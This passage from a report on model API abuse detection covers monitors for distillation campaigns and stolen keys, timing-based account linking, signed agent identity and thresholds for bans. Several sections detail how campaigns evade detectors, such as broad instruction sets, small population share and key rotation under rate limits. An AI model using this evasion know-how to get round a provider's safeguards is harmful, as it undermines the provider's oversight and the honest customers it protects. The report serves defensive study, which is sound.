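The score in step 5 compares how concentrated the group's questions are at two scales:

score = ln(concentration by broad topic) − ln(concentration by near-identical wording).

Unrelated questions would give a concentration of 1. A group with values of 20 and 2 has a score of 2.3. Honest users who all paste the same template might have values of 20 and 15, for a score of only 0.3.

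Setting the threshold was one of the hardest parts. Thresholds that Khilar set once, on early weeks, gave false alarms 12% of the time in later weeks instead of 1%. Khilar instead scored whole past weeks, each against the month before it. The common shortcut of simulating honest weeks by drawing past accounts at random breaks up groups of honest users who were asking about the same things.

The table shows the results for the 17 later weeks. A detection counts only if the alarm went off with the campaign present and did not go off on the same traffic without it.

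| How the monitor chooses a group | False alarms | Maths campaign | Same campaign, half its questions ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|
| By size and direction | 1.8% | 86% | 0% |
| By direction only | 1.9% | 100% | 57% |
| By direction, keeping the best of up to 20 groups | 1.9% | 97% | 0% |

Monitors that scored accounts one at a time caught at most 1% of these campaigns in the development weeks and raised more false alarms. Under other settings, the direction-only version caught 50% to 96% of the campaigns that included ordinary questions. The false-alarm rates are less certain than they look, because Khilar tested many overlapping samples of accounts from each week. The false alarms all fell in two or three of the 17 weeks.

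The monitor mostly caught campaigns with a narrow subject. In the development weeks, the size-and-direction version caught 93% of maths campaigns and 62% of coding campaigns, but only 1% of campaigns that used a broad set of general instructions. A company that wants to copy a model's general abilities would send instructions more like the broad set.

Avoiding the monitor made a campaign's answers less useful for training. Khilar trained a small model on 3,000 answers from the maths campaign, and its score on a maths test rose by 10.4 percentage points. Campaigns that escaped every detector produced gains of at most 4.4 points, 42% of that increase. However, this result comes from one small model and 400 test problems, and models that already had the skill learned just as much from campaigns that were harder to detect.

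Earlier abuse can also distort the monitor's thresholds, just as it can distort an account's own baseline. When a campaign was already growing during the calibration weeks, the direction-only version's detection rate fell from 98% to 32%. Khilar recommends keeping a frozen copy of older data alongside the current reference, although this only partly restored detection in the development weeks.

### Small campaigns and honest benchmark runs

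The campaign's 50 accounts made up 14% to 50% of each test population, a far larger share than at a real provider. Among 100,000 accounts, they would be 0.05%. When colluding accounts were 2.5% of the population or less, Khilar found no detector that caught campaigns while keeping false alarms low.

Khilar built larger populations by pooling accounts from different weeks. The size-and-direction version's detection rate fell from 100% to zero as the campaign's share of the population shrank from 20% to 0.5%. It failed because it chose the wrong accounts. When Khilar gave the scoring step the campaign's true accounts, their scores exceeded the threshold at every population size. Examining up to 20 groups found most of these campaigns again, but only with an ideal threshold that a provider could not set in practice. The best practical threshold gave 5% false alarms.

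Honest customers can also trigger the alarm. Khilar simulated groups that ran GSM8K, a public set of school maths problems, on the model from three or ten accounts, as a company comparing models might. These groups triggered the size-and-direction version in 79% to 80% of the development weeks, about as often as distillation did. In the later weeks, the direction-only version flagged every run from ten accounts and 34% of those from three. Runs of MMLU, a broader exam, triggered the size-and-direction version in only 2% to 7% of weeks.

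The monitor detects any group whose questions concentrate on a subject that other users rarely raise. Khilar had expected it to detect machine-generated questions, but campaigns that used questions written by people set it off more often (94% of the time, compared with 79%). Benchmark runs and batch jobs can also set it off, and they are probably more common on a model API than among WildChat's users, so an API provider should expect more false alarms.

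### The benign-coordination barrier

Khilar explains these results by a "benign-coordination barrier", meaning that honest users coordinate too, often without intending to. Students with the same homework ask similar questions, and a company's scripts send the same template from several accounts. A monitor that looks for the most coordinated group will therefore find one every week, whether or not there is a campaign.

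The barrier is the score that the most distinctive honest group stays below in all but a small share α of weeks. If α is 1% and the top honest group scores below 3.2 in 99 weeks out of 100, the barrier is 3.2. The monitor will catch a campaign that scores 3.5 and miss one that scores 3.0. The barrier is useful because a provider can measure it without having seen a campaign.

The right threshold may also change over time. Khilar measured how strongly accounts agreed in real weeks, then shuffled the same questions among the accounts and measured again. If there were no coordination beyond chance, the ratio of the first result to the second would be 1. It was 1.14 in the development weeks and 2.22 in the later ones.

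A related result, which Khilar calls law matching, sets a limit on every possible test. "Law" here means a probability distribution. Suppose an honest group that behaves exactly as the campaign would is present in a share π of weeks. A test that catches the campaign with probability d must also go off with probability d when the honest group is present, because the data look the same. Those weeks alone produce false alarms at a rate of π × d. If the provider accepts a false-alarm rate of at most α, then

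d ≤ α / π.

If legitimate users ask the same questions as a campaign in half of all weeks, a test with a false-alarm rate (α) of 1% can catch at most 2% of campaigns. If this happens only once in 50 weeks, the limit rises to 50%. Better statistics can't raise these limits, but other evidence can, such as differences in payment method or timing between the two groups. Campaigns that pass on real customers' requests, as DeepSeek's did, may be nearly this hard to distinguish from legitimate use. Khilar did not test any campaigns of this kind and considers this the study's most important gap.

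If a campaign differs even slightly from honest groups, the provider can accumulate evidence over time. The number of weeks needed is roughly

weeks = ln(1/α) / D,

where D measures how different the weekly scores are with and without the campaign. With α at 1%, a D of 2 requires 2.3 weeks and a D of 0.1 requires 46. The formula assumes that the campaign doesn't change and that each week's score is independent of the others. A practical version of such a test took about three weeks to flag even an obvious campaign.

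### Accounts that take turns

In November, Khilar published the timing study, which uses only the times when each request arrives and its answer ends, not the content of the requests. A campaign usually runs a limited number of workers, each of which waits for an answer before sending its next request, and the campaign's software decides which key each request uses. If eight workers share 40 keys, there are never more than eight requests in progress at once, and soon after one key goes quiet, the worker that was using it starts a request on another. Forty independent customers have no such link, so the number of them active at once varies much more.

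The occupancy ratio R measures this. Let Xᵢ be the number of requests in flight on key i, and N the total over all the keys. Then

R = variance of N / sum of the variances of the Xᵢ.

For independent keys, the variance of the total equals the sum of the variances, so R is 1. R is below 1 when activity alternates between keys and above 1 when the keys are busy at the same time.

Suppose K workers are each busy a share p of the time and choose one of M keys at random for every request. The total in flight then has a variance of Kp(1 − p). Each worker is using a particular key with probability p/M, so that key's count has a variance of K(p/M)(1 − p/M), and the M keys together have Kp(1 − p/M). Dividing the first result by the last gives

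R = (1 − p) / (1 − p/M).

With eight workers busy 75% of the time over 40 keys, the variances are 1.5 and 5.89, and R is about 0.25. The number of workers cancels out, so R depends almost entirely on the fraction of time they are busy.

Khilar tested this on a small language model on a single server, with simulated people, campaigns and companies as its customers. In one run, a campaign that chose keys at random had an R of 0.096. In a later run, random groups of 40 simulated people had an average R close to 1. A pool that six AI agents shared had an R of about 0.6, probably in part because agents spend time waiting for their tools.

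The pattern is different when all the workers take the next key from one shared list. The keys in use at any moment are then neighbours on the list, and the activity moves down it and starts again at the top. Khilar calls such a pool a ring. The provider can recover the order of the list from timing alone, because only nearby keys are regularly busy at the same time.

### From a few known accounts to the rest

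Timing was most useful when the provider already knew some of the accounts. In the content study's development weeks, 94% to 100% of the accounts that the monitor flagged belonged to the campaign, but the monitor flagged only 12% to 31% of the campaign's accounts. Timing could help find the others.

The method ranks every other key by how well its activity fits that of the known keys. It uses three scores. A key scores highly on the first if it is busy when the known keys are idle, on the second if its requests tend to start within a second of the known keys' answers ending, and on the third if it is busy at the same time as the known keys. To choose among the scores, the software hides each known key in turn and checks which score is best at finding it again.

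In a live test with 742 keys, this method started from a random 20% of a pool and ranked the remaining keys with an AUC of 0.92 to 1.00 within 20 minutes. It did so for four kinds of pool, including a campaign that chose keys at random and an honest company. Khilar then added simulated pools to three hours of real traffic from the Chutes trace. Two of those hours stayed unopened until the software was final. The AUC for the same four kinds of pool was 0.94 to 1.00, among 1,611 to 3,069 real accounts. Anthropic says it often bans distillation accounts within two hours, so a ranking that takes 20 minutes could be ready before the ban.

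Three other kinds of pool did worse in the live test, scoring between 0.64 and 0.81. In an earlier run, the pool of AI agents scored 0.5, which is no better than guessing. This is a serious gap because so much API traffic now comes from agents.

For the campaign that chose keys at random, Khilar's ranking had an AUC of 0.97. But when Khilar took as many keys from the top as the pool contained, only 72% of them belonged to the pool. The rest belonged to someone else, so the ranking is suitable for choosing accounts to examine, but not for deciding which to ban.

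Content can also extend a known group of accounts. In the content study, Khilar started from 30% of a campaign's accounts and added the 50 accounts whose topics best matched theirs. This recovered 96% to 100% of the campaign in populations of up to 10,000, though Khilar used ideal thresholds and knew the size of the campaign. Nobody has yet tested timing analysis that starts from accounts picked by a real content alarm. Such an alarm would pick the accounts with the most distinctive questions, which may be less useful for timing than a random sample.

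### Searching without known accounts

If the provider doesn't already know any of the operator's accounts, it has to compare every account with every other. Khilar planted a ring of accounts in each of the three hours of Chutes traffic, two of which were held out, and this search missed the ring every time.

An approximate formula explains why:

observation time = κ² × N × τ / θ².

N is the number of accounts, τ is how long an account's activity stays correlated with itself, and θ is the strength of the ring's pattern. The constant κ allows for some accounts being much busier than others. Chance correlations between unrelated accounts shrink as the provider watches for longer, but more accounts produce more of them. κ was estimated at 1.9 from simulated customers, but the Chutes traffic required about 3.2, which makes the time needed 2.8 times as long. With 3,014 accounts and a τ of 5.3 seconds,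 a planted ring with a strength of 2.7 would take more than six hours to find, which is longer than Khilar's one-hour samples.

The search did find a stronger ring that Khilar had not planted. In the development hour, 46 real accounts completed between 183 and 191 requests each, almost all to the same model. If the same requests had been assigned to the accounts at random, the counts would have had a standard deviation of about 14, so the accounts were almost certainly taking requests in rotation. The formula gives 59 minutes for a ring of this strength, 6.8, and the search first recovered the whole ring at 60 minutes.

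Khilar found a similar group of 56 accounts in one of the held-out hours, but only by repeating the search on the busiest accounts after the main test had failed. The same hour contained 16 accounts with exactly 273 requests each, all active at the same moments and each using a different model. This looks like someone comparing models. The trace doesn't show who ran any of these groups, and sharing accounts in this way may be legitimate on Chutes.

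Checking a group of accounts that the provider already suspects is easier than searching all accounts. On the Chutes traffic, the software found no link in 96% to 100% of random groups of real accounts, and its results for 10 of the 11 planted pools matched Khilar's predictions. But some campaigns leave no trace linking their accounts, and the ten matches include pools where Khilar had predicted the software would find nothing.

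### Experiments on suspected accounts

A provider can also test a suspected link between accounts by experiment. In Khilar's version, the server secretly picks requests at random, each with a 50% chance, and delays the end of their answers by 150 milliseconds. If the same worker then moves to another key, its next request starts later too. If that worker sends 60% of the requests that start on the other keys within the next second, the average start time of all those requests will be 0.6 × 150 = 90 milliseconds later after a delayed answer than after an undelayed one.

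The provider made the coin tosses itself, so it can work out exactly how likely such a difference is to arise by chance. It reassigns the heads and tails at random thousands of times and counts how often the difference is at least as large as the real one. In the live tests, this method linked separate halves of several pools, but it also linked the honest company's keys, which share workers in the same way. Khilar advises using the delay only on accounts already under suspicion, partly because it slows down any program that waits for the end of an answer.

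The content study simulated a stronger intervention, in which the provider slows a flagged group at random times and checks whether its work moves to other accounts. An honest team whose software moved its work this way set off the test 82% to 98% of the time. These experiments can show that accounts work together, but they provide no evidence that the accounts are copying a model.

### Precision when honest firms share keys

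In the live tests, the honest company had four workers taking jobs from one queue and sending them over ten keys. Its R was 0.097, against 0.096 for the campaign that chose keys at random. The software gave both the same label, and nothing in their timing distinguishes them.

The precision of a search therefore depends on how common such companies are. If c campaigns and b honest groups share keys during the period, and the search finds both equally well, then

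precision = c / (c + b).

| Honest groups per campaign | Precision | Groups to review per campaign |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91% | 1.1 |
| 1 | 50% | 2 |
| 10 | 9% | 11 |
| 100 | 1% | 101 |

Only groups whose accounts have no visible connection count towards b. A company that keeps all its keys under one billing account does not count, because the provider already knows that the keys belong together. The difficult cases are resellers and teams that use several separate accounts.

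The Chutes trace gives a rough idea of b. Each of the three hours contained one group of accounts that Khilar's software labelled as a rotation, or about one for every 2,600 active accounts. At that rate, a provider with 100,000 active accounts would have about 39 such groups. If all of these were honest and two campaigns were also active, precision would be 2/(2 + 39), or about 5%. The rate is probably lower at a provider that ties accounts to verified identities, but no provider has published a figure.

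Khilar therefore recommends starting from an alarm that detects copying, and using timing only to find the rest of the group. This avoids the problem of rare campaigns among many honest groups, but the result is only as reliable as the alarm. The honest company's keys were the easiest to find from a few known ones, with an AUC of 1.00. If a benchmark run on a few accounts sets off the content alarm, timing could lead the provider to all of that customer's other accounts, including those doing unrelated work.

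## Checking declared identity

Timing cannot separate a distillation campaign from an honest company that spreads its jobs over several accounts, but the company could tell the provider which accounts it owns. More generally, a client can declare who it is and prove it, which leaves less to infer from behaviour. Honest agents have a reason to do so, because being automated makes them "guilty by association" with abuse, according to slides presented to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards.

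Web Bot Auth is a draft standard for bots to prove their identity to websites. Model APIs already identify every caller by its API key, but anyone who copies the key can use it.

### Forged names

The name in a request's header is easy to forge. In *AI Agent Impersonation*, the security firm Cequence describes following one attacker who posed as 32 different AI bots while hunting for credentials. Abu-Fadel reports that in the survey of 300 American financial leaders mentioned earlier, 79% said they had found malicious bots impersonating AI assistants or search crawlers. While 95% were confident they could tell real assistants from impostors, only 45% had detected and stopped forged traffic in real time.

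These are vendors' figures. Cequence sells bot protection, and Fingerprint, which ran the survey, sells device identification. The 79% is also a share of respondents, so it doesn't show how many requests carry a false name.

Muse, Meta's personal agent, made 19.5 million of the 58.2 million requests from AI-controlled browsers that DataDome counted in September 2026. Muse did not identify itself at that time, according to Rijo (2026) in *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test*, so those requests had no declared identity to check. *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* (2026) concludes that agents' declarations will remain a liability until agents can prove them.

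### How a signed web request works

Web Bot Auth uses a pair of linked numbers called a private key and a public key. Only the private key can produce a signature, but anyone with the public key can check it. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, describe the protocol. Suppose a travel company's agent visits an airline's website:

1. The travel company keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key at a fixed address on its own domain.
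2. For each request, the agent lists what it will sign. The list must include the airline's domain and the address of the public key, along with a creation time, an expiry time and a code that identifies the key.
3. The agent signs these items with the private key. It adds three headers to the request, which contain the signature, the list of signed items and the address of the public key.
4. The airline's server fetches the public key, or uses a saved copy, and checks that the signature matches and has not expired.
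5. The airline decides whether to allow, slow down or block the request.

An impostor can copy the travel company's name but can't produce a matching signature. However, he could reuse a signature from a request he has intercepted. If the signature covers only the airline's domain, it will work for any page there until it expires. Meunier and Major recommend an expiry time of at most 24 hours, while Cloudflare suggests about a minute, according to *Explaining Web Bot Auth* (Rijo, 2026). The agent can also limit reuse to a single page by signing that page's exact address.

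A valid signature shows that someone with the private key signed the request. Meunier and Major state that it does not show who operates the agent, whether the agent is harmless or whether anyone authorised the request. *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) points out that a script can also use an agent's identity, so the signature does not show that an AI model is involved.

Cloudflare uses the protocol for a category it calls signed agents. In *The age of agents*, Lee describes these as agents that generally take instructions from an end user, sign their requests through the platform they run on, and comply with Cloudflare's policy. The first group included ChatGPT agent and Browserbase, a service that runs browsers for other companies' agents.

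A platform's signature can hide differences between its users. Cloudflare's Browser Rendering service, for example, runs browsers for many customers, so its signature does not show what a particular visit is for. Cloudflare's URL Scanner runs on the same service but has its own signature, so a website can treat it separately.

### Adoption in late 2026

Companies began using Web Bot Auth well before the standard was ready. According to the explainer *web-bot-auth*, the IETF working group had aimed to submit finished specifications by 30 April 2026. The group adopted Meunier and Major's text as a working draft only on 1 September. The table shows what some large companies had done by the end of October.

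| Company | Use of Web Bot Auth |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | ChatGPT agent signs its requests to websites |
| Google | Signs some requests from its Google-Agent, as an experiment |
| Amazon | Signs browser traffic from its AgentCore platform with one key for the whole service; plans separate keys for customers |
| Meta | Has signed a small number of requests from Muse and a search crawler since about 12 October |
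| Cloudflare and Akamai | Check signatures for the websites they protect |

Google's *Authenticate requests with Web Bot Auth (experimental)* advises websites to keep checking network addresses as well as signatures, because Google does not yet sign every request. Meta has not announced its signatures, but DataDome's head of threat research, Jérôme Segura, noticed them in the company's traffic. He warned that websites still need browser fingerprints to catch unsigned bots.

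### Stronger credentials for a model API

Meunier and Major designed Web Bot Auth for agents and websites that have had no previous contact. A model provider has an account for every customer, so it could register a customer's public keys in advance and cancel a stolen one immediately. The provider would also need signatures that cover the body of the request, which contains the prompt and the choice of model. Web Bot Auth covers the body only if the agent adds a digest, a short code computed from the body.

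Five measures, some of them already available on model APIs, would each solve a different part of the problem.

**Short-lived credentials.** The retailer's nightly job could prove its identity to the cloud platform it runs on and exchange that proof for a token that the model provider accepts for an hour. The retailer would have no permanent key to leave in a readable file. A thief could still do damage in an hour, because stolen credentials can be tested within seconds and one attacker described earlier averaged more than 60,000 calls an hour.

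**Bound credentials.** A bound token works only with a private key held by one workload or device. In DPoP, an extension of the OAuth authorisation standard, the client signs a proof for each request, and the server checks it against the key named in the token. A thief who copies only the token can't produce the proof. If a security chip holds the private key, the thief can't copy the key either, but malware on the same machine may still be able to sign proofs with it.

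Meunier and Major recommend a different signing key for each agent, and the same principle applies to API keys. If the firm of 12 developers gives its coding agent and its overnight job separate keys, the provider can suspend one without stopping the other. But someone who finds the overnight job's key can still use it for something else.

**Delegated authorisation.** A delegated token names both a person and the agent acting for them. The lawyer's token might allow a research agent to use one model on her behalf and spend up to $20 before 6 p.m. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) proposes something similar for websites. Headers would identify the agent and the user, though the user could remain anonymous, and a token would link the agent to the user's existing account. Cloudflare already lets agents log in to a company's internal applications on behalf of a particular user instead of through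 a shared service account, according to wal.sh's *Cloudflare Agents Week 2026*.

A hijacked agent can still present a valid signature and token. *Know Your Agent* (Loosemore, 2026) therefore recommends checking three things before any important action: who sent the request, what the person allowed, and whether the action is within the service's own limits. These limits could include a spending cap or a requirement for fresh confirmation from the person, and they also protect the service when software provides no evidence of identity.

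Delegation is harder when many people use the same hosted agent, because only the agent is visible to the website. Cloudflare's *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) proposes a joint effort to solve this. Rijo's *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* (2026) reports that websites can already use a "Hashed User ID" to act against one abusive account without blocking the agent's other users. Cloudflare has announced a coalition to take delegation to standards bodies, but has not named its members.

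An honest reseller could give a model provider a similar label for each of its customers. The provider could then build a baseline for each customer instead of one for all of them combined. An illicit relay could invent the labels, so they would be useful only if the provider had reason to trust the reseller.

The provider can verify the identity of the person or company that opens an account, which makes it more expensive to open large numbers of false accounts. If each verified customer could open at most five accounts, someone would need 4,800 identities to open the 24,000 accounts that Anthropic described in February.

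Verification would also help with the search for linked accounts. In the earlier example with 39 honest groups and two campaigns, precision was about 5%. If verification showed that 35 of the honest groups each had a single known owner, only four false positives would remain, and precision would rise to 2/(2 + 4), or 33%. But verification does not stop someone who steals a verified customer's key, and a company can hide behind a shell company, as MiniMax did.

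The table compares these measures with a signed web request.

| Measure | What kind of operator? | Did the holder authorise the use? | Do the rules permit it? | Attack it stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed web request | Names a service, but a script could be using it | No answer | No answer | Posing as a known agent |
| Short-lived credential | No answer | Slightly better evidence than a permanent key | No answer | Using an old leaked credential |
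| Bound credential | No answer | Good evidence, unless the thief controls the device | No answer | Using a copied token on another machine |
| Separate key for each agent | Shows which agent should be using it | Helps reveal use for another purpose | Helps only if the purpose is known | Spreading one theft to other workloads |
| Delegated authorisation | Names the agent | Names the person and what that person allowed | Only for limits written into the token | Exceeding the user's permissions |
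| Customer verification | No answer | Shows who can give permission | Answers whether the customer may have an account | Opening many accounts under false names |

### Objections and replies

Reyzelman (2026) objects in *Intent, Not Identity* that a website can know who an agent is and still not know whether to admit it. Cloudflare similarly says that there are "wanted bots" and "unwanted humans". Supporters of signatures mostly accept this. Akamai, for example, first checks the signature and then lets each customer decide whether to allow, challenge, delay or block the agent.

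A signature is still useful for this decision, because a website can attach a record of past conduct to a name that others can't forge. But an abuser can abandon the name and publish a new one. A website can give unfamiliar names lower limits, though this also restricts honest newcomers.

Another objection is that a stolen signing key still produces valid signatures, and Web Bot Auth has no way to revoke a key immediately. The travel company can remove the key from its public list, but a website may keep using a saved copy of the list. In an example from Meunier and Major, the copy lasts for a day, so a website that fetched it an hour before the removal could accept the thief's signatures for another 23 hours. A model provider that checks its own register of keys would avoid this delay, but it would still accept the thief's signatures until someone noticed the theft.

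Small developers face extra work because they have to publish, protect and replace keys. They can use ready-made software, which exists in several programming languages, or a platform such as Browserbase that can sign for them. Using a platform is easier, but all its customers may share one identity, so abuse by one could harm the others.

Privacy is harder to reconcile with accountability. Meunier and Major acknowledge that signing reduces anonymity and advise developers to name a role or company, not an individual. This protects users, but the signature then can't identify which of them is responsible for abuse. A Hashed User ID can, but because it follows a person from site to site, it could also reveal their browsing. According to sysdesign-wiki's *Cloudflare — Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026), Cloudflare has described the general problem as a choice of two out of three properties: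 decentralisation, anonymity and accountability. On a model API, users lose less privacy because the provider already knows who pays for the account, but if it also collected identity documents, a breach could expose more data.

The last objection comes from Nemethi (2025), who accepts in *Web Bot Auth, not for agents* that signatures solve a real problem but argues that Cloudflare's system gives Cloudflare the power to decide which agents websites recognise. The company is large enough for this to matter. Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear say in *Content Independence Day, one year on* that more than 20% of the web uses its network and that nearly 80% of leading AI companies are also customers.

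Cloudflare, in *Building an open Agentic Internet*, responds that anyone can implement the standards and that it is only one option. This is a good answer for checking signatures, because any website can fetch a public key and check a signature itself. It is less convincing for admission to Cloudflare's list of signed agents. A small developer can publish a key without Cloudflare's permission but must apply to join the list, and many websites may find it easiest to rely on that list.

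### Comparing an agent with its declared purpose

Declared identity can make baselines much more precise. IETF's *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026) describes a file in which a developer publishes an agent's identity, purpose, expected request rate and public keys. A model provider could ask customers for the same information about each API key.

Suppose a firm registers two agents. One writes code and averages 18,000 requests a day, with a standard deviation of 4,000. The other summarises customer complaints without tools and averages 200, with a standard deviation of 20. A thief copies the second agent's key and uses it to make 1,000 coding requests a day. The extra requests raise the z-score by only 0.25 if the provider keeps one baseline for the whole firm, but by 50 if it keeps a separate baseline for the second agent.

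The declared purpose would help even on the first day, when neither agent has a history. A single request that returns the result of a tool call would contradict the second agent's description. The provider could also compare a new complaint summariser with other summarisers, a better peer group than all new accounts. *Introducing More Granular Controls for AI Bot Traffic* (Lyons, 2026) describes a similar change at Akamai, which now sorts AI bots into training crawlers, search crawlers, and agents or page fetchers so that websites can set different rules for each.

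A thief who steals the coding agent's key and uses it for coding would still match the account's description. Customers can also lie, or describe their purpose so broadly that almost anything fits. But the provider can check a specific lie against the account's behaviour. If a distiller claims to be running a benchmark but is still sending new questions three weeks later, the account no longer fits its description, even if its volume has never been unusual.

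Providers still need a baseline based only on behaviour for customers who declare nothing. Meunier and Major warn that a missing signature is not evidence that a client is automated, human or trying to hide, so a provider that treated it as a warning sign would mostly flag customers who had not yet adopted the signature system.

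## Setting thresholds and acting on an alert

A provider is rarely certain that someone is abusing an account, whether its evidence comes from behaviour or declared identity. It should accept more or less doubt depending on the action it plans, because mistakenly warning an honest customer does much less harm than closing their account.

### The cost rule

Let p be the probability that an account is abusive, F the cost of acting against an honest customer, and M the loss that acting on a real case prevents. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F, and doing nothing has an expected cost of p × M. Acting is therefore cheaper when

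p × M > (1 − p) × F,

which rearranges to

p > F / (F + M).

Suppose a thief will run up another $5,000 on a stolen key unless someone intervenes. A throttle, which limits how fast an account can send requests, might cost an honest customer $50 in lost time, so it makes sense if the probability that the key is stolen is above 50/5,050, or about 1%. A ban that would cost an honest customer $20,000 makes sense only if that probability is above 20,000/25,000, or 80%.

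The detector in the earlier example flagged about 1,000 innocent accounts and 45 compromised ones, a precision of 4%. Throttling all the flagged accounts would save the victims $225,000 and cost the innocent customers $50,000. Banning them all would save the victims the same amount but cost the innocent customers $20 million.

These thresholds assume that each response prevents the whole loss. If the throttle prevents $4,000 of the $5,000, a ban prevents only $1,000 more but raises the cost of a mistake by $19,950. Moving from the throttle to the ban then requires a probability of 19,950/20,950, or 95%, and this threshold rises as the throttle prevents more of the loss.

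The rule gives bad answers if the provider counts only its own losses. Distillers pay for their tokens, and the Chinese news article *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave up meaningful revenue, on trillions of tokens, by turning them away. A provider would act too late if it counted this revenue but ignored the harm to others, and it would ban too readily if it ignored its customers' lost working time.

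The rule is also harder to defend when the possible loss is very large. If M were $10 million, the threshold for a $20,000 ban would fall to 0.2%, and the provider could ban 499 honest customers for every abuser. The ban would still be justified on total cost, but those 499 customers would bear losses to protect other people. Blocking only the dangerous requests and leaving the account open avoids most of this unfairness.

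### Turning a score into a probability

The rule requires a probability, so it can't use the developers' z-score of 45 directly. A provider can estimate the probability by grouping past alerts into score bands and calculating the share of each band that proved abusive.

Precision should be calculated separately for each band of alert scores. Suppose the 50 highest-scoring alerts contain 30 real cases and the next 250 contain five. Precision is 12% over all 300 alerts but only 2% in the lower band. If a response is justified only when precision is at least 9%, it should be limited to the top 50, even though the overall figure is above the threshold.

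A threshold from one period may not suit another. On one of Khilar's timing measures, the top 1% of random groups of busy accounts scored above 6.7 in one hour of Chutes traffic. In another hour, the cutoff for the top 1% was at most 3.4. The alarm threshold of 6 had worked in simulations but produced too many false alarms in the first hour.

New evidence can then raise or lower the probability that the account is compromised. The calculation is easiest with odds, which are that probability divided by the probability that the account isn't compromised. An alert with 4% precision gives odds of about 0.045. If an unfamiliar address combined with unfamiliar code is 30 times as common among stolen keys as among honest accounts with the same alert, finding both raises the odds to 1.35, a probability of 57%. If the owner then denies sending the requests, and such a denial is 50 times as likely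 after a theft, the probability rises to over 98%.

### A ladder of responses

Because thresholds differ so much, a provider can respond mildly at first and more severely as evidence builds. The table applies the rule to six responses, using illustrative costs and setting M to $5,000.

| Response | Cost of a mistake | Threshold | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notify the owner | $5 | 0.1% | Warns the abuser if the owner is the abuser |
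| Cap spending | $25 | 0.5% | Doesn't stop cheap abuse |
| Throttle | $50 | 1% | Abuse continues slowly or moves to other accounts |
| Require new credentials | $500 | 9% | Fails if the thief can read the new key too |
| Review by a person | $60 per alert, right or wrong | 1.2% | Slow, and someone may read private requests |
| Suspend the account | $20,000 | 80% | A determined abuser opens another account |

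Review has a different formula because the provider pays for the analyst's time even when the suspicion is correct. If the analyst always reaches the right answer, a review is worthwhile when p × M exceeds its cost, so the threshold is 60/5,000, or 1.2%. Analysts can't check every alert above that threshold, so their time is most useful on cases where a throttle is already in place and the remaining choice is whether to suspend.

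Low limits on every account can also make abuse harder without any alert. Khilar simulated an attacker who had 40 keys, knew how all the timing detectors worked and tried to evade them. With a limit of 15 requests a minute per key, the attacker could give each worker its own key and keep 98% of the speed of ordinary rotation. With a limit of three a minute and eight workers, the best evasion kept 55% to 61% of that speed. With 40 workers it kept 83% to 87%, so the low limit mattered much less.

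A limit of three requests a minute would also slow legitimate agents. At the median times in TraceLab, an agent takes about six seconds per step, or ten steps a minute, so the limit would cut it to less than a third of its normal speed. This is a reasonable default for unverified accounts but a poor one for established customers.

### The first step for each case

When a key is stolen, the provider should notify the account's registered administrator and cap the key's spending at the same time. The message has to go by email or telephone, since a thief might receive anything sent through the API. If the owner doesn't recognise the traffic, the provider can disable the key and ask the owner to replace it. In the firm of 12 developers, disabling one key stops one person's work, whereas suspending the account would stop everyone's and punish the victim.

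Notifying the owner of an account used in an abusive campaign is a mistake, because it tells the operator which accounts the provider has found. An identity check is a better first step. According to Anthropic's September report, the company's systems can trigger one when they detect signs of unauthorised resale or use from an unsupported country, and accounts that fail lose access. The check usually takes an honest customer only minutes to pass, but someone with thousands of false accounts will struggle to pass it for all of them.

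Banning a campaign's accounts one at a time achieves little if the operator can replace them. When Anthropic banned Alibaba's first pool of accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to the second. Anthropic therefore tries to trace proxy accounts to the organisation behind them and act against the whole operation. This prevents a larger loss, but the provider has to be right about every account in the group. Khilar's timing method is too imprecise for that, since only 29% to 72% of its top-ranked keys belonged to the group across three kinds of campaign. It would be precise enough to justify requiring identity checks.

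Some controls make a ban more effective without needing an alert. According to an Anthropic support page, on several recent Claude models only the account that received Claude's coded reasoning, or a linked account, can use it in later requests. A distiller who loses an account therefore can't easily continue its saved transcripts from a new account.

The operator may also switch to another model or provider. Zhipu gave up trying to copy the cyber skills of Anthropic's Fable model and turned to the older Opus 4.6 and another American company's model because it judged their safeguards weaker. A provider that measures M only by the abuse that stops on its own platform will overestimate how much harm it has prevented.

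For an honest agent, the provider should ask the owner to confirm the change and let the agent keep working under a spending cap.

At the first alert, the provider doesn't know which of these cases it has, but the account's age and links to other accounts can help it choose a response. An established customer with a verified owner should get a message and a usage cap, which are suitable whether someone stole the key or the customer started running an agent. A group of recent accounts that share payment details should get an identity check.

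### Why spending caps must work first

A provider using a daily baseline can't compare a full day's traffic with earlier days until the day ends. A thief spending $100,000 a day spends about $69 a minute. If the theft starts at noon and the provider compares totals at midnight, the victim has lost $50,000 by then. A $500 cap would stop the same thief after about seven minutes, even on an account with no history.

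The cap works this quickly only if the provider checks it before accepting each request. If it relies on billing totals that arrive an hour late, the thief can spend another $4,200 after reaching the cap. The price of a request depends on the length of the answer, which nobody knows in advance, so the provider can reserve the price of the longest answer the request allows and release the unused part afterwards.

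A monthly cap gives little protection early in the month, when most of it is unspent. A firm that normally spends $100 a day could add a daily cap of $500. A thief running an agent that costs $890 a day would then hit the cap in a little over half a day. A new agent of the firm's own that cost as much would also hit it, so the account owner needs a way to raise the cap quickly through a separate login.

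Caps do not stop the thief who used one stolen key for three weeks at little cost, or a distillation campaign that sends six requests a day from each account. Baselines and searches for linked accounts are useful mainly for catching abuse like this, which stays below any sensible cap.

### What the ban figures measure

Anthropic published totals for bans and appeals on its Transparency Hub in July 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). The figures for the previous half-year are in the January edition of the same page (Anthropic, 2026).

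| | July to December 2025 | January to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Banned accounts | 1.45 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 52,000 | 398,000 |
| Bans overturned | 1,700 | 42,000 |
| Appeals as a share of bans | 3.6% | 3.5% |
| Overturned, as a share of bans | 0.12% | 0.37% |
| Overturned, as a share of appeals | 3.3% | 10.6% |

Bans rose almost eightfold, while overturned bans rose almost 25-fold. The share of banned users who appealed hardly changed, but appeals were three times as likely to succeed. These totals could mean that Anthropic banned more people wrongly or that its reviewers became more willing to reverse a ban.

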